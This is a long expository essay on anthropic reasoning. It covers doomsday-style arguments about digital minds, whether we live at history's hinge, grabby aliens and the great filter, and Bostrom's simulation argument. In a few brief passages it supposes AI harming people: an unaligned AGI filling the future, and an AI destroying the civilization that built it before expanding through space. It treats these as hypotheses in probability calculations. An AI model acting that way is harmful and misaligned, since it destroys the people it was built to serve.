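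The existence of other civilizations can also weaken that argument. Suppose many civilizations have the same two possible futures as in the worked example, and every value for the fraction that go digital is equally likely. The formula that Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin derived for the universal doomsday argument then lowers our own chance of a transition from 50% to about 5%, a much smaller change than a factor of 10⁸ would produce. A large enough fixed population elsewhere would remove the effect almost entirely, as it does in the doomsday argument.

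### Five explanations for the same fact

Even if we accept SSA and count all minds, it doesn't follow that there will be no digital transition. The calculation counts against futures in which most minds in the reference class are digital and don't seem to themselves to be early humans. There are at least five ways our future could turn out differently.

| Explanation | Minds that count | Chance of being an early human | Evidence that could test it |
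|---|---|---|---|
| No transition, and humans continue | 10¹² | 1 in 10 | Progress in computing, and what people choose to build |
| Humans die out before the possible date | 10¹¹ | Certain | Evidence about particular dangers |
| Digital minds exist but are not conscious, and humans continue | 10¹² | 1 in 10 | A tested theory of consciousness |
| Digital minds are conscious but outside the class, and humans continue | 10¹² | 1 in 10 | None, because it depends on a choice of rule |
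| We live in a simulation | Depends on how many simulated people there are | High if most digital minds seem to be early humans | Evidence about who would run simulations, and why |

Suppose you start with a probability of 50% for a future dominated by conscious digital minds, 20% for no transition, 20% for digital minds that aren't conscious, and 10% for early extinction. The update practically rules out the first possibility. The second and third remain equally likely, at about 14% each, and extinction rises to 71%. Extinction gains only because it gives the smallest total, as in the doomsday argument. Nothing in the calculation bears on whether people will build digital minds or whether such minds would be conscious, so those probabilities depend on the ones you started with.

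A forum post, *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, takes up the third explanation. It assumes that people build artificial general intelligence (AGI) but fail to align it with human goals, and that AI then fills the future. If that AI were conscious, we should expect to be AIs ourselves. We aren't, so perhaps it isn't conscious. The author doesn't put much weight on this argument, and suspects that anthropic reasoning is a poor way to predict a civilization's future from inside it.

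A comment on the post shows how much the conclusion depends on SSA. The commenter imagines two universes, in each of which 10¹¹ humans build an AGI that kills them. In one, the AGI is conscious and goes on to produce 10⁵⁰ conscious minds. In the other, it isn't conscious. A human who reasons by SSA gives odds of 10³⁹ to 1 that they live in the universe without conscious AI, whereas one who reasons by SIA gives even odds. If both universes exist, half of all humans live in each, so half of the humans who follow SSA are wrong. Another reader replies that this counts only humans. If the AIs also follow SSA, only about one observer in 10³⁹ is wrong. Both counts are correct, and which one matters depends on the reference class.

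A more basic problem is that the argument reaches a conclusion about computers without using any facts about computers. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) warns against a related inference, from the fact that every conscious system we know of is biological to the claim that consciousness needs biology. Every conscious system we know of also lives on Earth, and this doesn't show that only Earth can support consciousness. The paper says that researchers have to argue for and test any claim that consciousness needs biology. The anthropic version uses numbers of minds instead of a list of known cases, but it also lacks that supporting argument and testing.

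People have disagreed for decades about the fourth explanation, that digital minds are outside the reference class. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the doomsday argument implies change and not necessarily doom, because our descendants might be too different to count. In *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, Bostrom (1998) suspected that this was a viable alternative, but added that it is bad news for anyone who hopes to live on as a posthuman. A year later, in *RE: reasoning under computational limitations*, Bostrom wrote that whether humans and posthumans share a reference class was an unsolved problem. According to *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, defenders of the argument often put all intelligent creatures in the class and infer that any descendants we have probably won't be intelligent.

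There is also a principled case for a narrow reference class. A forum post called *The Meta-Anthropic Argument* points out that people wonder about their place in history mainly when they live soon after the invention of science and have no better way to answer the question. Later minds will know more and won't ask, so we shouldn't be surprised that we ask early. Olum had already considered this and objected that it would make experiments useless. In 2004, physicists were still looking for the Higgs particle. Civilizations that have found it no longer wonder what its mass is. If we exclude them for that reason, our failure to find it tells us nothing about its mass, because everyone left in the class has failed too. Olum couldn't see what would justify excluding galactic civilizations but not these.

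The rule of Azhar, Guth and Namjoo offers a possible justification. Physicists about to search for the Higgs are in the same subjective state whether or not they will find it, so the result is informative. But nobody has ever wondered whether they would turn out to be a 21st-century human or a galactic colonist. As with birth rank, the number of minds in our state is the same whether or not the future is digital, unless some of the digital minds are simulations of people like us.

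### How this compares with the youngness paradox

The argument resembles Guth's inference, under the proper-time cutoff, that no civilization in our universe is a second ahead of us. Both start from a fact about ourselves and use a count of observers to reach near-certainty about something nobody has examined. Guth's factor is exp(10³⁷) and the worked example's is only 10⁸, but neither is based on knowledge of how civilizations develop.

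The large numbers have different origins, though. Guth's disappears if we follow every universe to its end. Following human history to its end strengthens the argument against a digital future, because the count then includes all the digital minds, while a count that stopped today would include none. So the factor of 10⁸ is not an effect of truncation.

The digital population is also hypothetical, whereas the young universes all exist. The figure of 10²⁰ is an assumption, and assuming 10³⁰ instead would have given a factor of 10¹⁸.

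The background temperature gave cosmologists a clear reason to reject the proper-time cutoff. The case against the rule that we are typical of all minds, counted equally, is weaker. The rule makes it very surprising that we are not small animals or members of a galactic civilization, but its supporters can reply that small animals aren't conscious and that civilizations stay small, and no measurement yet contradicts them.

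Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, point out that we already know we are not typical of some classes, such as compact objects with a mass between 10 and 100 kg, so any claim that we are typical needs scrutiny. They accept that someone could favour theories in which we are typical by giving them higher prior probabilities, but say that this should be explicit. In the worked example, that would mean starting with odds of 10⁸ to 1 against a future full of conscious digital minds. Few people would accept those odds without a reason based on facts about computers, brains or human choices.

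### What experts expect

Forecasts by people who study the subject are evidence of that kind. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly life can go for them.

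The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create them. The median probability of their creation was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents based these figures on trends in AI, possible regulation and the risk that a catastrophe comes first. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, they expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years.

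Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably includes too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. But AI researchers gave similar answers in another survey. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these researchers' median probability of AI with subjective experience was 1% for 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

The experts who gave the 73% were asked whether anyone will create digital minds, but the factor of 10⁸ applies only to a future with 10²⁰ of them. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the factor to the 73%, which would reduce it to about 1 in 37 million. A billion digital minds would increase a total of 10¹² by only 0.1%, so our not being among them would be almost no evidence against their existence.

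An argument against vast numbers of digital minds counts against there being any only if we add something like Pereira's first premise, that creating one would lead to many. Suppose there is a 90% chance that digital minds would come to outnumber all others by a huge factor if anyone created them. Ruling out that outcome lowers the probability that anyone ever creates them from 73% to about 21%. If the chance is only 50%, the probability falls to about 57%. The size of the anthropic factor hardly matters, since a factor of 1,000 would give almost the same results as 10⁸. The result depends much more on how likely a few digital minds are to lead to a vast number, which is a question about technology, economics and law.

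## Whether it is improbable that we live at a turning point

Many forecasts about AI imply that people alive today will witness the most important event in human history, and might influence how it turns out. Some writers think we should doubt these forecasts before looking at any evidence about AI, because history is long, only one period can be the most important, and it would be a strange coincidence if that period were ours.

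The essayist Freddie deBoer makes this argument in *The Temporal Copernican Principle* by counting years. If our species lasts 300,000 years, someone who lives to 100 will see 0.033% of that (deBoer mistakenly writes .33%). He thinks it is a very bad assumption that this fraction is special, and he criticises people who expect AI to transform civilization soon for making that assumption.

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) gives a more careful version. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from Derek Parfit, who thought the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good one could expect to do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it for later.

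Two views imply that our time is exceptionally influential. The first is that people will soon build AI that surpasses humans, and that whoever controls it, or the AI itself, will fix the values that guide civilization from then on. The second is that we live in a "time of perils", when we can already destroy ourselves but haven't yet spread to other planets or learned to manage the danger.

MacAskill considers the claim that we are among the million most influential people ever, in a civilization that goes on to settle the stars. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), your prior probability of being among the top m of n people in any respect is m/n. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, that probability is one in 10¹⁸, about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in 100 million. The self-indication assumption (SIA),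 which MacAskill accepts, cancels the doomsday argument but not this result, because this calculation takes the size of the population as given.

### Dividing history by years, births or growth

Scott Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replies that the right unit depends on the kind of event. Asteroid strikes are equally likely in any year, so deBoer's method of counting years works for them. The greatest playwright in history could be anyone, so we should count people instead. New weapons and inventions come from technical and economic progress, so we should count growth.

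Measured in years, the life of someone who has just turned 80 covers 80/300,000, or 0.027%, of human history so far.

A lifetime spans a far larger share of human history if we count births instead of years. deBoer and Alexander agree that about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. With about 8.3 billion people alive, that implies nearly 120 billion births so far, about twice the figure in the older doomsday calculations. At roughly 130 million births a year, an 80-year life spans about 10 billion births, or 9% of the total.

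MacAskill puts the world economy's current growth rate at about 3.5% a year. At that rate, output grows nearly 16-fold in 80 years, so about 94% of the total rise in yearly output happens within one 80-year life. But this measure gives too little weight to early advances. Alexander points out that raising a field's yield from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than raising it from 10,000 to 10,100, so he prefers a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts equally. World output tripled during deBoer's lifetime, which by Alexander's estimate is about 20% of all growth on this scale. An 80-year life at 3.5% annual growth would include about half.

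| Unit | Share of history so far | Share if humanity also has a vast future |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 0.027% | 1 in 12.5 million |
| Births | 9% | 1 in a million |
| Growth, in dollars | 94% | 1 in 10⁶⁷ |
| Growth, on a logarithmic scale | 50% | 2% |

The shares of history so far differ because people and output are concentrated in recent times. Over the past 300,000 years, births averaged about 400,000 a year. There are now about 330 times as many, so a recent lifetime's share of history is about 330 times larger when measured in births than in years.

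However, a share of history so far doesn't give the probability of a future event. Alexander notes that if the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all people would have been right to expect the end in their lifetime. But if the end could be millions of years away, the chance that it comes in our lifetime is lower, and Alexander doesn't know how to calculate it.

The last column of the table shows how much a long future could matter. For years and births, it uses MacAskill's figures of a billion more years on Earth and 10¹⁶ more people. He calculates that 2% growth for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so the column caps growth at one present-day world economy per atom, which is still extremely generous. Measured in dollars, our 80-year-old's share falls from the largest to the smallest. On the logarithmic scale it is still about 2%, because nearly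 all of the billion years would pass without growth.

Cutoffs in proper time, the most obvious clock for cosmologists to use, give absurd predictions. The convenience of calendar years for measuring human history is likewise no reason to expect decisive events to be spread evenly over them. The past offers a rough test of whether they are. Alexander suggests that humanity came closest to destroying itself in 1983, because of a false alarm about nuclear missiles. If such dangers were equally likely in every year, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the worst one in 300,000 years to have happened so recently, but it is much less surprising if they depend on technology.

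This favours counting growth rather than years, but it doesn't settle how to measure growth. deBoer objects that progress slowed sharply around 1970. Alexander responds by using productivity instead of output, which lowers the share of growth that falls within deBoer's lifetime from 66% to about 35% in absolute terms, and from 20% to about 15% on a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic scale also has no natural starting point. Alexander's 20% implies a starting output of about $500 billion a year, roughly that of 500 million people living on $1,000 each. If we start from $1 billion instead, the 80-year-old's share falls from a half to about a quarter.

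Alexander estimates a 15% chance that the greatest advance so far falls within a given modern lifetime. Since there have been two very large changes, the farming and industrial revolutions, he doubles the figure to get a prior of about 30% for another change that large in our lifetime, from AI or anything else. This prior assumes that such changes will keep coming at the same rate per unit of growth, which two cases can't establish. But the calculation still shows that deBoer's tiny figure depends on his choice of unit.

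### Whether early people have more influence

The philosopher Toby Ord objects to treating all times alike. Commenting on MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, an earlier version of the argument, he points out that some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity dies out or permanently locks in its values in one century, it cannot do so in a later one. Early centuries are therefore more likely to contain such an event than late ones.

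Ord illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession. If you know nothing about how likely an event is in each period, and n periods have passed without it, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord also measures time in lives lived, treating the next century as about a twentieth of human history, which raises the chance to about 5%. Ord's preferred variant of the rule halves both figures.

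MacAskill replies that under Laplace's rule, the first person ever born should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person who would ever live, even knowing that billions would follow. The probabilities also don't add up to 1. If there will only ever be three people, the rule gives a total probability of 3/4 that one of them is the most influential, although one of them must be. Ord answers that the rule is meant for events that preclude later ones, not for qualities like strength. He is estimating the chance that a decisive event happens this century, whereas MacAskill is estimating the chance that we can influence the future more than almost anyone else.

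Being early adds little influence in itself. MacAskill notes that the first person has only about twice as many people living after them as the median person does. It matters more that civilization is still small and on one planet, because each person's resources are a larger share of the whole and messages reach everyone almost at once. MacAskill accepts this as important evidence. But we might stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, so this evidence doesn't favour this century over the next.

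MacAskill also argues that influence grows with knowledge. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and they knew nothing of most threats to humanity's survival. They would have done more good by passing their money on to us, and for the same reason we should expect later people to use our money better than we can. Mogensen (2022) replies in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that this makes us more influential than everyone before us, which SSA also makes improbable. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill must therefore think that ordinary historical evidence can overcome a prior that low.

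### How much evidence it would take

Evidence often overcomes far lower priors. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but you can be confident of the order as soon as you see the cards. In Alexander's example, a newborn has a 0.05% prior chance of being in Los Angeles, but should abandon that figure after seeing the Hollywood sign through the window.

MacAskill accepts this but thinks our case is more like dealing out a deck and finding every suit in perfect order, which would make you suspect that nobody had shuffled it. If we seem to live at the hinge of history, we should similarly suspect that we have reasoned badly. People notice the importance of events around them more easily than that of distant ones, and anyone who wants more action against extinction has a motive to exaggerate. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si told his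 ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

To raise a prior of 1 in 100 million to 10%, we would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill estimates that this ratio is about 3 for a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. In the earlier post, he supposes that equally convincing evidence would appear 1% of the time even if the claim were false, which limits the ratio to 100.

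But some of the evidence is much stronger than that. MacAskill's own calculation shows that growth near today's rate can't last 10,000 years. He says that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, we should be at least 10% confident that it falls within our 10,000-year period. If history lasts a billion years, the prior for any given 10,000-year period is 1 in 100,000, so the evidence from growth raises the probability 10,000-fold.

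If we spread that 10% evenly over the 10,000 years, an 80-year life gets 0.08%. If fast growth lasts only 500 years and we spread the 10% over those, it gets 1.6%. In the post, MacAskill puts the probability that ours is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, an estimate he calls very unstable. These figures are all low, but far higher than one in 10¹⁸. They depend mainly on how closely influence is tied to growth, which is a question about how technology shapes history.

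### What the low prior assumes about the future

MacAskill's prior is so low partly because the claim he considers includes a vast future. Mogensen objects that this differs from Parfit's claim, which was that our time is decisive because humanity might not survive it. On MacAskill's definition, if we knew that we lived at the hinge, we would already know that humanity survives, so we would have no urgent reason to prevent extinction this century.

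Mogensen considers what happens if we only expect a large future on average. SSA requires us to work out the fraction for each possible future and then average the fractions, rather than divide by the average number of people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. If it is, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential people alive or yet to be born. This possibility alone makes the overall prior at least 1 in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude higher than one in 10¹⁸.

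Even if we assume a vast future, most of the improbability of living at a turning point comes from living early, which any forecast of a vast future already implies. Among a trillion trillion people, the chance of being one of the first 120 billion is about 1 in 8 trillion. If the million most influential people are all in that early group, a random member of the group has a 1 in 120,000 chance of being among them. So a forecast that AI will be decisive soon adds only a factor of 120,000 to the improbability.

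### Mogensen's second doomsday argument

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen 2019) starts from the assumption that we are influential and considers what this implies about the length of the future. Suppose that either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live. In both cases, 10 billion of them live during the time of perils, when they can affect whether humanity survives, and nobody else is as important. A random person has a 1 in 10 chance of being that important if the total is small, but 1 in 10,000 if it is large. If you start with a 5% probability for the small total, learning that you are that important raises it to about 98%.

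The doomsday argument uses birth rank to get the same result, and SIA cancels it. Mogensen argues that SIA can't also cancel the evidence from importance. You know that you are here now, at a place and time that someone occupies whichever total population is correct. That knowledge favours the small total by 1,000 to 1, and SIA's correction is only large enough to cancel this. Your birth rank gives no further evidence about the total, but Mogensen argues that your importance does.

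Mogensen's numbers seem to count against this last step. If someone occupies your place and time under both hypotheses, you must be one of the 100 billion people who exist under both. Ten billion of those are important whichever total is correct, so your chance of being important is 1 in 10. Learning that you are important then gives no further support to the small total, and SIA cancels the whole effect. Someone who accepts SSA without SIA still reaches 98%, but can't apply the same factor again for birth rank.

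Mogensen considers alternatives to the conclusion that the end is near. One is that the risk of extinction never falls, so our time isn't special. But a constant risk of 15% per century would make extinction more likely than not within 450 years. Another possibility is that we live in a simulation of an important period. Mogensen leans towards a third, that we have less influence than we think. The world may be so complex that our efforts make no difference to its future. But doubting our influence doesn't make an AI transformation any less likely in our lifetime, because it could happen whether or not we can affect it.

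## What our early date in cosmic history shows

We also seem early in the history of the universe, which is 13.8 billion years old. The Sun will shine for about 10 billion years, but the smallest red dwarfs, the dim stars that make up about three quarters of all stars, will burn for about 10 trillion. If life can arise around red dwarfs, nearly all the time available for it is still to come. Some researchers infer from our early date that no observers live around red dwarfs. Others infer that expanding civilizations will soon leave no room for new ones, which would have implications for what we, or the machines we build, are likely to do.

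### When life is most likely

Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, calculate how the chance of life is spread over the history of the universe. They add up the habitable planets at each date in a region that expands with the universe. The total depends on how fast stars form, how many have each mass, and how long stars last. They assume that stars of every mass are equally likely to have an Earth-like planet where water is liquid, and that life is equally likely on all such planets.

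On these assumptions, life is most likely about 10 trillion years from now, around stars with a tenth of the Sun's mass. Only about 0.1% of the probability falls before the present. But this result depends on counting red dwarfs. If we count only stars with roughly the Sun's mass, the peak is now. Including stars down to a quarter of the Sun's mass moves the peak to about a hundred times the universe's present age.

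The calculation needs no measure for eternal inflation, because it covers only the history of our own pocket universe. It does assume that we should expect to live at a typical time for life.

*Solar Hegemony* (Kipping 2025) makes the same assumption and tries to explain both our early date and our living around a Sun-like star. It finds that the best explanation is that small stars don't produce observers. The two facts are about 1,600 times more probable under that explanation than under luck alone, about 70 times more probable than if no new observers arise anywhere after some date, and about 33 times more probable than if there is a limit on how long planets stay suitable. Either limit could explain why we are early, but not why our star isn't a red dwarf. Assuming planets stay suitable for 10 billion years, Kipping is about 95% confident that stars below 0.34 solar masses, which are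 two thirds of all stars, have no observers.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) would work against this conclusion, because it favours universes with far more observers, such as one with observers around every star. Kipping accepts that such a prior could outweigh the factor of 1,600, but objects that people with priors this extreme can hardly learn from data.

Brewer and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion. They treat our own star as evidence about how observers are divided between Sun-like stars and red dwarfs, as in Alice's inference from being born in Wales. If we start out thinking every division equally likely, this evidence lowers the chance that red dwarfs have more than 90% of these observers from 10% to 1%, but it lowers the chance that they have more than half only from 50% to 25%. This is consistent with Kipping's factor of 1,600, which counts against one hypothesis, that red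 dwarfs are just as suitable as the Sun.

The calculation also counts individuals, so it may only show that Sun-like stars support larger populations, not that they have more inhabited planets. We can infer from our date when life arises around Sun-like stars, but not when it arises around red dwarfs unless we think the two are connected. Brewer and colleagues conclude that life around red dwarfs may be uncommon, but that most of it could still be in the far future.

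### Hard steps and a deadline

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that we are even earlier than a count of habitable planets suggests, because evolution is slow. They use Brandon Carter's 1983 model, in which a civilization requires n "hard steps", stages of evolution that would each take, on average, much longer than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life may be one. The chance of completing all n steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization.

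Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n. On the rare planets that complete every step, each step and the time left at the end take T/(n + 1) on average. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total, of which about 1.1 billion remain, which suggests four steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about 12. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate.

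If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the earliest 1% of civilizations. Even if none stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, we are among the earliest 11%.

Hanson and colleagues explain our early date with a deadline. They suppose that some civilizations become "grabby", meaning they spread at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent civilizations like ours from arising there. Once grabby civilizations fill the universe, no others can arise in empty space. Any civilization that finds itself in empty space, as we do, must have arisen before that deadline, however long red dwarfs keep burning.

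The model has three parameters.

| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hard steps | Timing of life on Earth | 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| How often grabby civilizations appear | Our date, treated as a typical starting date for one | About one per million galaxies |
| Speed of expansion | We see none in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

Our date can serve as evidence even if we never expand, as long as a grabby civilization could have started at that time.

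The estimate of speed relies on a second selection effect. Civilizations that expand slowly would leave us plenty of time to see them coming, and the regions they occupied would usually look much larger than the full Moon. Civilizations that expand at nearly the speed of light arrive soon after their light does, so they would already occupy most places from which we could have seen them, and we wouldn't exist there to observe them.

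With these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. If our descendants expand, they will meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each grabby civilization will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

The model assumes that our date is typical and uses it to set the timescale, so the typicality of our date can't count as a successful prediction. Kipping's analysis suggests that a deadline doesn't explain why we orbit the kind of star we do. Hanson and colleagues object that the red-dwarf explanation assumes advanced life must follow a path much like Earth's. Many of the supposed problems with planets around small stars would hardly matter on a world covered by ocean.

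### Different clocks

Whether we are early depends on what we count. Hanson and colleagues use one standard formula in which the rate of star formation t billion years after the big bang is proportional to t × exp(−t/4). By that formula, about 86% of the stars that will ever exist have already formed, and two thirds had formed before the Sun did.

| What we count | Where we come |
|---|---|
| Years in which stars shine | In the first 0.14% |
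| Stars formed | After the first 86% |
| Time on habitable planets, with all stars equally suitable | At about the first 0.1% |
| Civilizations, with six hard steps and some very long-lived planets | In the first 1% |
| Civilizations that arise before a deadline | At a typical point, by assumption |
| People in our own civilization, if it fills a million galaxies | In the first 1 in 100 billion |

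The last row uses Olum's assumption of about 100 million people per star and 100 million stars in an average galaxy. A million galaxies would then hold 10²² people at any one time, compared with roughly 10¹¹ humans born so far.

A deadline therefore makes us typical only if we count just the civilizations that haven't yet expanded. If we also count the people or digital minds living in expanded civilizations, we are again extremely unusual. This is then the same argument as the one against a digital future, except that the minds fill galaxies rather than computers.

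### How SSA and SIA change the estimates

Tristan Cook recalculated the model under several anthropic rules in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Cook says that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with a reference class of observers in civilizations that haven't expanded. But when Cook applies SSA to this class, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is about 85%, ranging from 64% to 92% with different priors.

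Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our early date can be typical even if no deadline cuts off later civilizations, provided that long-lived planets aren't habitable. Someone who is certain that those planets can support advanced life should instead expect grabby civilizations in our future. The dispute over aliens therefore depends largely on whether planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life, which astronomers can study.

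Cook also thinks that Hanson and colleagues change reference class partway through. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but they find that we are early by comparing us with civilizations on all planets. If they used the narrower class throughout, we would not be especially early, because star formation ends and all life on such planets appears within about 50 billion years. If they used the wider class throughout, our early date would itself be evidence for fewer hard steps or shorter-lived planets. Hanson responds to these criticisms in *Cook’s Critique of Our Earliness Argument*.

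Under SIA, Cook finds less than a 0.1% chance that we are alone. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, explains why SIA gives a fairly definite answer. It favours a universe where civilizations are common, but if expanding ones were too common, they would have taken over our galaxy before we appeared. Before we take any search of the sky into account, the chance that at least one is visible to us is

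1 − v³,

where v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. This is 87.5% at half the speed of light and 27% at nine tenths. Olson's formulas also imply that expanding civilizations occupy half of space on average, close to the estimate by Hanson and colleagues, although Olson doesn't need hard steps to get there.

SIA also favours slow expansion, because civilizations that expand slowly leave more room for people like us. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord 2021) shows that SIA multiplies the prior probability of each expansion speed by 1/v³, where v is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light. This raises the probability of a tenth of the speed of light by a factor of 729 relative to nine tenths. Olson and Ord treat this as a testable prediction about technology. But the chance of seeing no one is v³, so if a search certain to find any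 visible civilization found none, the result would exactly cancel the shift.

### Whether the great filter is ahead of us

The "great filter" is whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter will develop into an expanding civilization. If the filter is early, few planets ever produce a civilization like ours, whereas if it is late, many do, but nearly all of those civilizations fail to expand. Grace (2010) argues in *SIA doomsday* that SIA makes a late filter much more likely.

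Suppose that exactly one civilization in some large region will expand. If the filter is early, only that civilization reaches our stage. If the filter is late, 1,000 civilizations reach our stage and 999 of them fail. If we start by giving the late filter a 1% probability, SIA multiplies its odds by 1,000, which raises the probability to 91%. Our own chance of expanding then falls from 99% to about 9%.

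*SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* examines why SIA cancels the ordinary doomsday argument but not the two-dimensional one. A late filter, unlike a longer future for humanity, puts 1,000 times as many civilizations in our position.

SSA gives no shift if the reference class contains only civilizations at our stage, but it can favour a late filter if the class also includes the huge populations of expanded civilizations. Grace later compared three anthropic principles in a study whose abstract appears in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015). Two reliably raise the estimated risk of human extinction, while the effect of the third, SSA, depends on the parameters.

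Olson and Ord get a similar result from their model. Let q be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand. The emptiness of space around us limits how many expanding civilizations there can be, so a lower q allows more civilizations like ours. SIA therefore multiplies the prior for each value of q by 1/q. If every value from 1% to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the median falls from about 50% to 10%. Developing the technology to expand would raise the estimate, because we would have got past some of the dangers.

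*SIA won't doom you* points out that arguments about the filter depend on time, and we know our date. If civilizations everywhere reached our stage at about the same time, none would have had time to expand, and an empty sky wouldn't mean that most fail. This is a good objection to the simplest version of Grace's argument, but Olson and Ord include our date in their model and still get the factor of 1/q. They assume that civilizations have been appearing over billions of years.

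Simulations are a more serious problem. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that if expanding civilizations simulate people like us, SIA also favours worlds in which some civilizations survive to do so. If each expanding civilization runs the same number of simulations, and simulated people greatly outnumber everyone else in our position, the number of people like us depends on how many civilizations expand, not on how many fail first. The factor of 1/q then disappears. In a comment on the forum version of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook likewise reports that SIA doesn't imply doom once the model includes such simulations.

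In an infinite universe, the argument also needs a measure. Olson and Ord count observers within a volume that expands with the universe, which is a natural choice within one pocket universe.

### What early life on Earth tells us

The filter could be early if the origin of life is extremely unlikely. Life began on Earth within about half a billion years, which might seem to rule this out. Brewer and colleagues show that the evidence is weak. Let λ be the rate at which life arises on a suitable planet, t_a the time it took on Earth, and t_now the present age of the Earth. If we take for granted that life began before now, the likelihood of its starting when it did is

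λ exp(−λt_a) ÷ (1 − exp(−λt_now)).

With t_a at 0.5 billion years and t_now at 4.5 billion, the formula is highest when λ is about two per billion years, but it is then only 3.3 times as high as when λ is close to zero. Even if life almost never arises, the few planets where it has arisen will include some where it started early.

The factor rises to about 7 when we account for when we appeared, on a planet with a window of perhaps 10 billion years. Life could still be extremely rare, so this step could be an early filter, unless we accept Neal's rule or SIA. Under either, our existence alone favours a high λ.

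### Whether AI could be the filter

A catastrophe caused by AI is a late filter only if nothing expands afterwards. Cook notes that an AI might destroy the civilization that built it and then become grabby itself. Observers in another galaxy would then see an expanding civilization like any other.

Suppose AI nearly always destroys its makers, and we consider two possibilities equally likely. In one, the AI spreads through space, and the fraction q of civilizations that lead to expansion is 90%. In the other, the AI stops working or stays at home, and q is only 1%. The factor of 1/q makes the second possibility 90 times as probable as the first, though humans die in both. It would give the same advantage to a theory in which 99% of civilizations live happily on their home planets and choose not to expand. Olson and Ord include both extinction and voluntary abandonment of technology among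 the reasons q could be low.

The filter argument therefore lowers the probability of expansion by humans or AIs, but it doesn't show whether we will survive or become digital. A civilization could move entirely onto computers and never leave its own star, or it could fill a galaxy with biological people.

Hanson and colleagues find a related conflict between hoping that humanity will expand and hoping to find aliens. If one civilization in R becomes grabby, R must be over 10,000 before we should expect one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. If each civilization lasts a million years, R must be over ten million before we should expect another to be active there now. Anyone who thinks humanity has a good chance of becoming grabby should therefore expect that no other civilization has existed in our galaxy.

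These conclusions depend on expansion being easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that industry run by AI could spread quietly, so the lack of visible galactic empires doesn't rule it out. We could then infer little from an empty-looking sky about how fast civilizations expand. If quiet machines also left young planets alone, new civilizations could keep arising among them, so no deadline would explain our early date.

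## Simulation arguments under different counting rules

We may also seem to live early because we are wrong about the date. If later civilizations run many detailed simulations of the early 21st century, most people who seem to live now may be in one. Simulators might also prefer eventful periods, which would explain why we seem to live near a turning point.

### From a fraction to a credence

Nick Bostrom set out the best-known argument of this kind in 2003. It concerns ancestor simulations, in which a civilization recreates its own history in enough detail for the people in it to be conscious. Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations at our level that reach a "posthuman" stage, when they have enough computing power to do this. Let f_I be the fraction of those that choose to, and N the average number of simulations that each of them runs. If every simulation contains as many people as lived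 in a real civilization before that stage, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

f_sim = f_P f_I N ÷ (f_P f_I N + 1).

Suppose one civilization in 100 reaches the posthuman stage, and one in 100 of those runs a billion simulations. Then f_P f_I N is 100,000, and only about one person in 100,000 is unsimulated. If N can be this large, f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is tiny. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

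1. Almost no civilizations at our level reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost none of those that reach it run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

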